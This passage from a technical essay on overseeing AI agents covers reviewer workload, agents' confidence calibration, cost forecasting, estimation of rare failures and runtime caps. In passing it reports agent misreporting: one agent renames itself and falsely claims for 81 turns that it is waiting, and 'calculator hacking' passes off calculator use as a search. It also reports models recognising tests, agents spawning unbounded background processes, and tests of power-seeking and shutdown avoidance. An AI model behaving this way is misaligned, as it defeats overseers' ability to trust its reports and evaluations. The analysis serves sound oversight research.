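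*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared the same maintainers before and after they adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that their overall workload rose. People submitted more pull requests in the first month, and submissions from bots kept increasing after that. Quicker feedback may attract more work, which the queueing models leave out when they assume a fixed arrival rate.

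Waiting times and approval rates cannot show whether busy reviewers miss more errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on human oversight of AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that companies test reviewers more directly by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and comparing how many they catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have enough time.

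## Forecasting failures and overruns

A reviewer who cannot check every run can still catch most failures if warnings flag most of the bad runs. With such warnings, an agent's results can vary a lot without causing much trouble. How much a warning helps depends on when it comes. A warning before a run lets the overseer give the task to a person instead, and one during the run lets the overseer stop it. After the run, the agent has already spent the money and taken its actions, so a warning can only show what to check or undo.

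### Calibration and discrimination

The easiest warning to obtain is the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to have succeeded. This confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80%. To measure calibration, testers group runs with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

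Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher for successes than for failures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for uninformative confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better.

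Suppose three agents each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks and give a probability of success for each task. Agent G gives 80% every time. Agent H gives 95% on 80 tasks, of which it completes 76, and 20% on the other 20, of which it completes 4. Agent J has the same results as H but gives 60% where H gives 95%, and 50% where H gives 20%.

| Measure | Agent G | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
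| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Failures found by checking the 20 least confident runs | about 4 | 16 | 16 |

Agent G's confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which runs to check. The overseer can use it to estimate that 20 runs will fail, but not which ones, so checking 20 runs finds no more failures than a random sample would. J's percentages are badly wrong, but their order is as informative as H's. An overseer with a record of past results could correct them by reading J's 60% as 95% and its 50% as 20%, but no such adjustment would help the overseer choose which of G's runs to check.

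The Brier score nevertheless ranks J below G. Rabanser and colleagues' overall measure of predictability would rank the two agents the same way, because it is 1 minus the Brier score. They use "predictability" only for well-judged confidence, and they note that an agent with good discrimination and poor calibration can still support selective automation. The Brier score also improves with accuracy alone. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.05, which is better than H, even though its stated confidence doesn't help identify which runs failed.

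### The Princeton results

In the Princeton study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA's open-ended questions, where some of the newest models got worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to judge on τ-bench because it allows only a few kinds of action and the simulated customer's replies may show whether the agent did well.

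The trend is better on τ-bench, but the level is lower. All the agents were severely overconfident on it, and for all but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, accepting only the most confident runs gave no better accuracy than accepting runs at random. Those two did only modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped somewhat in choosing which answers to accept, and only Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

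The τ-bench figures are also imprecise. With 26 tasks and five runs each, an agent with 80% accuracy fails in only 26 of 130 runs, and many of those failures are probably repeats on the same few tasks.

After each run, the researchers gave the agent its full history and a list of things to consider, such as whether it had encountered errors, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because most users can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities, and because training a separate predictor requires labelled data.

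Confidence that an agent states after finishing a task can help a reviewer decide which work to check, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to assign the task to the agent. By the time a τ-bench agent states its confidence, it has already issued the refund or changed the booking. A forecast based on the instruction alone would probably be less accurate, because the agent would not yet know which errors it would encounter.

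### What discrimination is worth

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's stated confidence can reduce the need for human review. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous) and stated its confidence. The questions were part of audits of past care, so a reviewer could still correct a verdict before anyone relied on it.

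The researchers then simulated a simple rule, under which a person reviews every verdict whose confidence is below a threshold. If the rule sends a share e of cases to review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = (1 − e) × a + e × h

where a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps and h is the reviewers' success rate. No reviewers took part, and the researchers assumed that h was 90%. For each system, they used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81%, which is the target of 76% plus a safety margin. They then tested that threshold on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound was at least 76%.

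| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5, although their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. If the overseer chose cases at random, they would have to review nearly half of them to reach 81% accuracy with either system. If confidence identified every error, reviewing about 9% would be enough. Choosing cases by Sonnet 5's confidence therefore achieved about half of the possible reduction in review, and choosing them by GPT-5.4's achieved about a fifth.

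Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair because the two systems had similar accuracy but different discrimination, so the comparison shows what can happen, not what usually happens. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, which supports measuring both. But accuracy predicted the amount of human review much better than AUROC did. If we exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to send every case to a person, the published figures give a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and the share of cases reviewed. For AUROC the correlation is only 0.11, and one would expect it to be negative.

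One reason is that many systems state only a few different percentages, so the overseer has few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five, and no threshold short of full review met the 81% target. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.711, but needed review of 61.9% of cases. MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy and a lower AUROC, yet needed review of only 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target, with a reliability of 87.4%. An overseer could avoid this by reviewing only a random share of the cases at the borderline percentage.

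The result also depends on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They may do worse, since cases that make an agent unsure may also be difficult for people, and a reviewer with a long queue may make more mistakes. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right in 68% of cases, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right in 81%. Poor discrimination makes an arrangement depend more on its reviewers. Under the 90% assumption, no threshold in this study could raise reliability above 90%.

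### Forecasting cost before a run

Agents are poor at forecasting how many tokens a task will take. Bai and colleagues had eight models estimate their own token use on coding tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. Before estimating, each agent could look through the code and run commands, but not attempt a repair. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even those estimates account for only about 15% of the variance in actual use (0.39²). No forecaster could predict some of the remaining variance, because token use on the same task varies from run to run.

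Every model also underestimated token use. The error was largest for input tokens, where estimates stayed small even for runs that used millions. An overseer can fairly easily correct a steady bias by multiplying the estimates by a factor taken from past runs. The weak correlation is a greater problem because it means the estimates often rank tasks in the wrong order. They may still be good enough to flag some of the tasks that use the most tokens for approval.

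Making a forecast can also use more tokens than it saves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many on the forecast as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

### Updating the forecast during a run

Evidence from the run itself improves cost forecasts considerably. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, present a forecasting program that watches an agent from outside and revises its estimate after every call to the model. It splits a run into segments and describes each one by three numbers:

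- n, the number of calls to the model
- g, the growth in the length of the input from the start of the segment to the end
- b, the tokens used beyond n times the input length at the start

If segment B follows segment A, the value of b for the two together is

b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

The last term is there because every call in B processes the text that A added. If an agent reads files that add 20,000 tokens to its history and then makes 30 more calls, those calls process 600,000 extra tokens. Reading a large file early in a run therefore uses many more tokens than reading it near the end.

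TokenCast learns from recorded runs to predict these numbers for the rest of a run, and combines the result with a direct prediction of the remaining tokens. In one coding run, the forecast rose when a test failed and fell again after a workaround passed. The program makes no calls to a language model, and on coding tasks its forecasts take about 33 milliseconds per run in total.

Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 11,712 runs by agents built on six models, across four sets of tasks. Before a run started, its average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best rival method in each comparison. During a run, after calls had finished, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 27.8% smaller. With GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, for example, its average error was 144,000 tokens before the run, compared with 152,000 for the best rival, and 80,000 during the run, compared with 115,000. Error falls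 during a run partly because fewer tokens remain to be forecast. The comparison with rivals is more informative, although three of the four were designed to predict the length of a single response and the researchers had to adapt them.

A range is more useful than a single estimate for setting a budget. The table shows how often the actual figure fell inside ranges that should have contained it 90% of the time.

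| When the forecast was made | TokenCast | Agent's own range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 82% | 53% |
| After each completed call | 91% | 77% |

TokenCast's ranges included the actual token use more often than the agents' own ranges did, partly because they were wider. Those made before a run spanned about 750,000 tokens on average, roughly twice the width of the agents' ranges. An overseer who budgeted for the upper end would seldom run out of money but would often reserve far too much.

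The researchers also replayed 288 recorded coding runs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop each one. This method used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget at the same completion rate. A run counted as complete if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it had solved the task, so the method might have saved tokens partly by cutting off successful runs.

The method also needs records of similar tasks. On a new kind of task, its errors during a run were 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of that kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'. A company that keeps its logs could collect 20 tasks quickly, but forecasts will be least reliable for unfamiliar work, where an overseer most needs them.

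### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that stops to ask a question warns its overseer in time to change the result. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

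Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The evidence for calibration is weak. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a random tenth of its decisions would also ask more often on complex tasks. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the rate of questions partly reflects how strongly that training encourages them. A better test would make the agent continue without an answer and check whether it fails more often at the points where it asked.

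Questions also take people's time. An agent that asks about everything is no different from one that needs approval for every step, and people may stop reading its questions carefully.

### The limits of self-reports

Stated confidence and questions both depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong and reporting it. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures. An overseer who relies on an agent's reports therefore needs to retest those reports after each update, even if the new model is more capable.

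Agents can also overlook evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The study examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The mistake that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of runs, and no response removed the error.

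These percentages are rough, because an AI model did all the annotation and because evidence is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the same kinds of flag would be false alarms.

Still, the annotations suggest that a separate checker could have caught most of these failures by reading the evidence the agents did not use. Nobody has yet tested such a checker on these runs, and an AI checker could share some of the agents' blind spots.

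## Estimating rare and severe failures

If an agent deletes a customer database once in 100,000 runs, its overseer will have few or no past cases to learn from. The overseer also cannot learn much about this risk from the variance of the agent's results.

Suppose agents K and L both cause an average loss of $10 per run, with a standard deviation of $10. K loses nothing in half of its runs and $20 in the other half. L loses $9.90 in almost every run, but about $1,010 in one run out of 10,000, so its worst loss is about fifty times as large as K's. In a test of 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that L's large loss never occurs. L's measured variance would then be zero, and L would look safer than K.

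### Measures of severe failure

Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs. It loses nothing in 980 of them, $100 in 15, $1,000 in four and $50,000 in one.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Share of runs with a loss | 2% |
| Severity | Mean loss in the runs that failed | $2,775 |
| 99th percentile | Loss that 99% of runs do not exceed | $100 |
| Conditional value at risk (99%) | Mean loss in the worst 1% of runs | $5,450 |

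Multiplying the failure probability by the severity gives the mean loss, $55.50 per run. A high percentile does not reflect the size of the losses above it. If the largest loss had been $500,000, the 99th percentile would still be $100, but the conditional value at risk would be $50,450.

That sensitivity also makes conditional value at risk hard to estimate. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 runs. If the run that lost $50,000 had caused no loss, the conditional value at risk would have been only $460.

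### The Princeton safety measures

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For tasks with one, an AI judge rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), and the harm score is 1 minus the average rating. The two combine as

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

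In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agents had to verify customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, avoid unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. The judge read the whole record of each run, so it could count a skipped identity check even if the caller was the real customer. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare.

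The harm score is misleading on its own because it covers only the runs with violations. An agent that commits nine minor violations and one severe one in 100 runs has a harm score of 0.675. If a developer eliminates the nine minor violations, the harm score falls to 0 even though the agent is safer. The combined safety score correctly rises from 0.97 to 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other measures could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. This is sensible, but the safety score is also an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99, and so would one that committed only minor violations in 4% of runs. An overseer therefore also needs the number of severe violations, and the study breaks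 violations down by severity.

### The rule of three

An agent that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each run, independently, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

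p ≈ 3/n

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At $2 per run, 300,000 runs would cost $600,000. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no further failures.

The rule also shows that a small benchmark provides only weak evidence that severe failures are rare. Each agent in the Princeton study did 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench. If none contained a severe violation, the upper bound on the rate of such violations would still be 2.3%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the runs covered only 26 different tasks and repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. With 26 independent runs, the bound would be about 11%.

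If the hazard rate is constant, the same formula applies to continuous operation, with hours in place of runs. Ruling out a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone could not establish the very high reliability that life-critical software can require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might need a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years.

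Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But no feasible test can show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.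 Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a clean record. For someone with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

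t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. To conclude from such a test that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it beforehand.

#### What could supplement testing

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found that each kind has limits:

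- Success with similar products. If a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. Ten successes leave a one in twelve chance of failure.
- Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones. These reduce the risk of new faults, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.
- Mathematical proof. A proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the system in use.

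Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. Butler put more weight on proof. In *Design for Validation*, he and Johnson call for formal mathematical validation of life-critical systems, which they say is practical only if engineers design the systems with it in mind.

These supplements don't work well for agents. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on open-ended tasks, and a new model is rarely a small change to an old one. Proof is more promising for a simple program that restricts what the agent can do. But few agents need to be as reliable as flight controls. If a failure costs a few thousand dollars, a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable, and 30,000 runs without a failure are enough to show it.

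### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn more from the same number of queries if they measure how close each one came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once, so a single answer would probably not reveal the risk.

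The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

They forecast the worst of n queries by extending the line to a share of 1/n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line at the top end for many kinds of distribution.

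On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of one in a thousand. −ln p has then halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 3% for the worst query in 10,000 and 18% for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that hardly ever occurred in testing would be fairly easy to trigger with the worst query in deployment.

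#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with more than 200 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These two results imply that the other 28% of forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

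In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether some system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. But when no prompt in the test set had exceeded 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method.

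Because only ten points determine the line, a forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. No one has checked it against the billions of queries that a popular model receives. Cost is another obstacle for agents, since running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times at $2 per run would cost $200,000.

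#### Extensions in 2026

Later work mostly improves parts of the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which could be used as inputs to the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. This extrapolates by a factor of only about two, so it provides little evidence about forecasts over longer ranges.

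*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents, instead of changing the forecasting method, so that results on a small set of tasks give a good forecast of the worst case on a larger set. This could make the forecasts more useful, but it does not necessarily make the worst case less severe.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of the more common steps that lead to it. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of over 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces over 5,000, and one in ten of those produces over 20,000. The probability of an answer of over 20,000 words is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, the method creates variations on the prompts that produced the longest answers, so testers do not have to wait for the rare event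 to happen by chance. It needed as few as 200 queries to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The method generates its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. An agent either deletes a database or does not, so testers would first have to define what counts as a near miss.

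### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates failure rates from real requests. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compared the predicted failure rates with those in real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

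OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

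For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these larger changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

The method works only for fairly common failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

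Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and a certain severe failure can occur only in those. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs of such tasks without the failure would show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 among them, and therefore below 1 in 100,000 overall. This would take a hundredth as many runs as ordinary sampling, but the saving depends on knowing which tasks can produce the failure.

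The researchers also replayed about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, so another model imitated the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, a separate model could not distinguish the simulated runs from real ones better than chance. For GPT-5.4, misbehaviour rates in the replays were also close to the real ones. This is good evidence that replays can estimate the rates of common failures, but it doesn't show that the imitation reproduces the unusual conditions that might cause a rare one.

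### When estimates stop applying

Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this measure requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these. An estimate from past runs may therefore not hold for future ones.

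A change in the mix of tasks can make an estimate far too optimistic. Suppose an agent has completed 300,000 runs without failure, including 300 that involved refunds in a foreign currency. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 overall but 1 in 100 for foreign refunds. If foreign refunds become 10% of the work, the same record is compatible with an overall failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may partly explain this.

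An updated model needs new evidence of its reliability, because an update can bring new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking, for instance, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a repair could make a system. A company that does 10,000 runs a month would need 30 months to collect 300,000 runs without a failure, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

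Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that the model could tell them apart when asked, but doesn't show that it acted differently. Its reasoning did mention being evaluated more often in alignment tests, in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use.

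Test runs without failures only bound how often a model misbehaves in tests, so adding more runs cannot show how often it misbehaves in deployment if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests, and GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them that way. However, a company that gives an agent a new kind of work has no earlier conversations of that kind to replay.

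## Limits enforced while an agent runs

A failure rate measured on past work may not apply to new work or a new model. A hard limit avoids this problem because it doesn't require a forecast. If the software that pays for an agent's model calls blocks spending above $5 on a run, the run costs at most $5, however erratically the agent behaves. But the limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

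### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who build real-time software, such as the controller for a car's brakes, need to know the longest time a program can take. *Constraint solving for high-level WCET analysis* (Prantl, Knoop and colleagues, 2009) explains that worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis computes an upper bound on this time, and that it requires a bound on every loop and on how deeply functions can call themselves. If a loop reads at most 100 sensors and each reading takes at most 20 microseconds, the loop takes at most 2 milliseconds.

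Even in ordinary programs, these bounds can be hard to find. According to *Bound Analysis of Imperative Programs with the Size-change Abstraction (extended version)* (2012), timing tools rely on programmers' annotations or on simple techniques such as pattern matching. The paper's tool found a bound for 93% of loops in a standard set of timing benchmarks, but for only 830 of 1,345 loops of one kind in another collection.

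An agent's main loop usually runs until the model stops calling tools. The code doesn't determine when that happens, so the developer has to set a limit. With a cap of 50 steps and a timeout of one minute per step, a run lasts at most 50 minutes. This guarantee is weaker than the brake controller's, which always completes its work within the bound, because the agent may reach step 50 with the work half done.

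### Caps on steps, time and spending

The main frameworks for building agents let developers cap the number of steps. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of the projects (0.7%). This figure does not estimate how often agents get stuck, because they confirmed the loops by reading code rather than observing agents run, and excluded agents that keep working without making progress, which cannot be detected from code alone.

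Some of these loops could end only if the model gave the right kind of answer. In an assistant published by Nvidia, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" and tried again, with no limit on retries. The history the model had to process also grew with each retry.

A cap can also fail to stop a run if it limits each attempt but not the number of attempts. If an agent may take ten steps per attempt, but another program keeps rejecting the result and starting a new attempt, the run never ends even though every attempt stays within the cap.

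Step caps also don't limit work that continues after the agent has stopped. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, found that the agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. A developer can limit these processes by running the agent in an isolated environment and shutting down the whole environment after a set time.

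A time limit can stop a command that hangs only if it can interrupt a step in progress. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a system for running agents under declared limits. They found that their software checked the time limit only between attempts, so one task with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

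Enforcing the limits exposed another mistake. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts, but the median attempt by a real agent took 48 seconds, so few runs would have had time for a second. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a scripted worker that finished in about 0.4 seconds. The team now allows 90 seconds per attempt and recommends checking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

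#### Spending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 software projects. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are.

Many tools check spending only after a model call, when the money is already spent. Checking beforehand can also fail if several sub-agents share a budget. If $4 remains and three sub-agents each check the balance before starting a $3 call, all three go ahead and spend $9 in total. In Khan's experiment, sub-agents sharing a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent when only one at a time could check the balance and reserve money.

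Reserving money for a call requires estimating its cost. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost and releases the unused part afterwards, so it could refuse a 20-cent call when a dollar is left in the budget. More exact estimates add about one to two seconds to each call. With reasoning models, even a cautious estimate can be too low, because suppliers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the supplier's controls over reasoning.

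When several steps share a budget, someone also has to decide how to divide it. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, model a chain of agents whose answers become more reliable as they get longer, with diminishing returns. In their example, five agents share 12,000 tokens. Leaving aside errors in reasoning, their formulas give the chain a 61% chance of success if the agents get equal shares. The best split, which gives more tokens to agents whose answers improve slowly with length, raises this to 74%. The paper assumes how reliability grows with length, so the example shows only that equal caps can be wasteful.

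### Detecting stalled loops

Stopping a run when it stalls is less wasteful than stopping every run at the same length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes several ways to detect a stall. Software can look for an exact repeat of recent actions and their results, measure how similar consecutive actions are, or track progress on a task-specific measure. It can then prompt the agent to try something else, block the repeated action, return to an earlier checkpoint or ask a person for help. The book recommends keeping a step cap as well, since no detector catches every stall.

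The system in *Bounded Loops* can stop a run after a set number of consecutive attempts that change no files. In tests with a scripted worker, a limit of three such attempts saved between three and seven attempts out of a maximum of ten. In an earlier version, the limit could fail because the software compared the files with a copy made before the run, so after one change, every later attempt appeared to have changed files too.

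Any such detector depends on its definition of progress. An agent that updates a timestamp on every attempt would never appear to have stalled.

### Where stopped work goes

A cap can also apply to the reviewer. Agent B's tasks take 5 minutes to review in 90% of cases and 55 minutes in the rest. If the reviewer stops every review at 20 minutes, the mean falls from 10 minutes to 6.5 and the second moment from 325 to 62.5. At five tasks an hour, utilisation falls from 83% to 54%, and the queueing formula gives an average wait of

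(5/60) × 62.5 / (2 × (1 − 0.54)) = 5.7 minutes

Without the cap, the average wait was 81 minutes. But with the cap, a tenth of the tasks, or about four in an eight-hour day, are left unresolved, and each needs another 35 minutes of review. The benefit of the cap depends on what happens to these tasks.

| What happens to a review stopped at 20 minutes | Average wait, short reviews | Average total wait, long reviews |
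|---|---|---|
| No cap, so this never happens | 81 minutes | 81 minutes |
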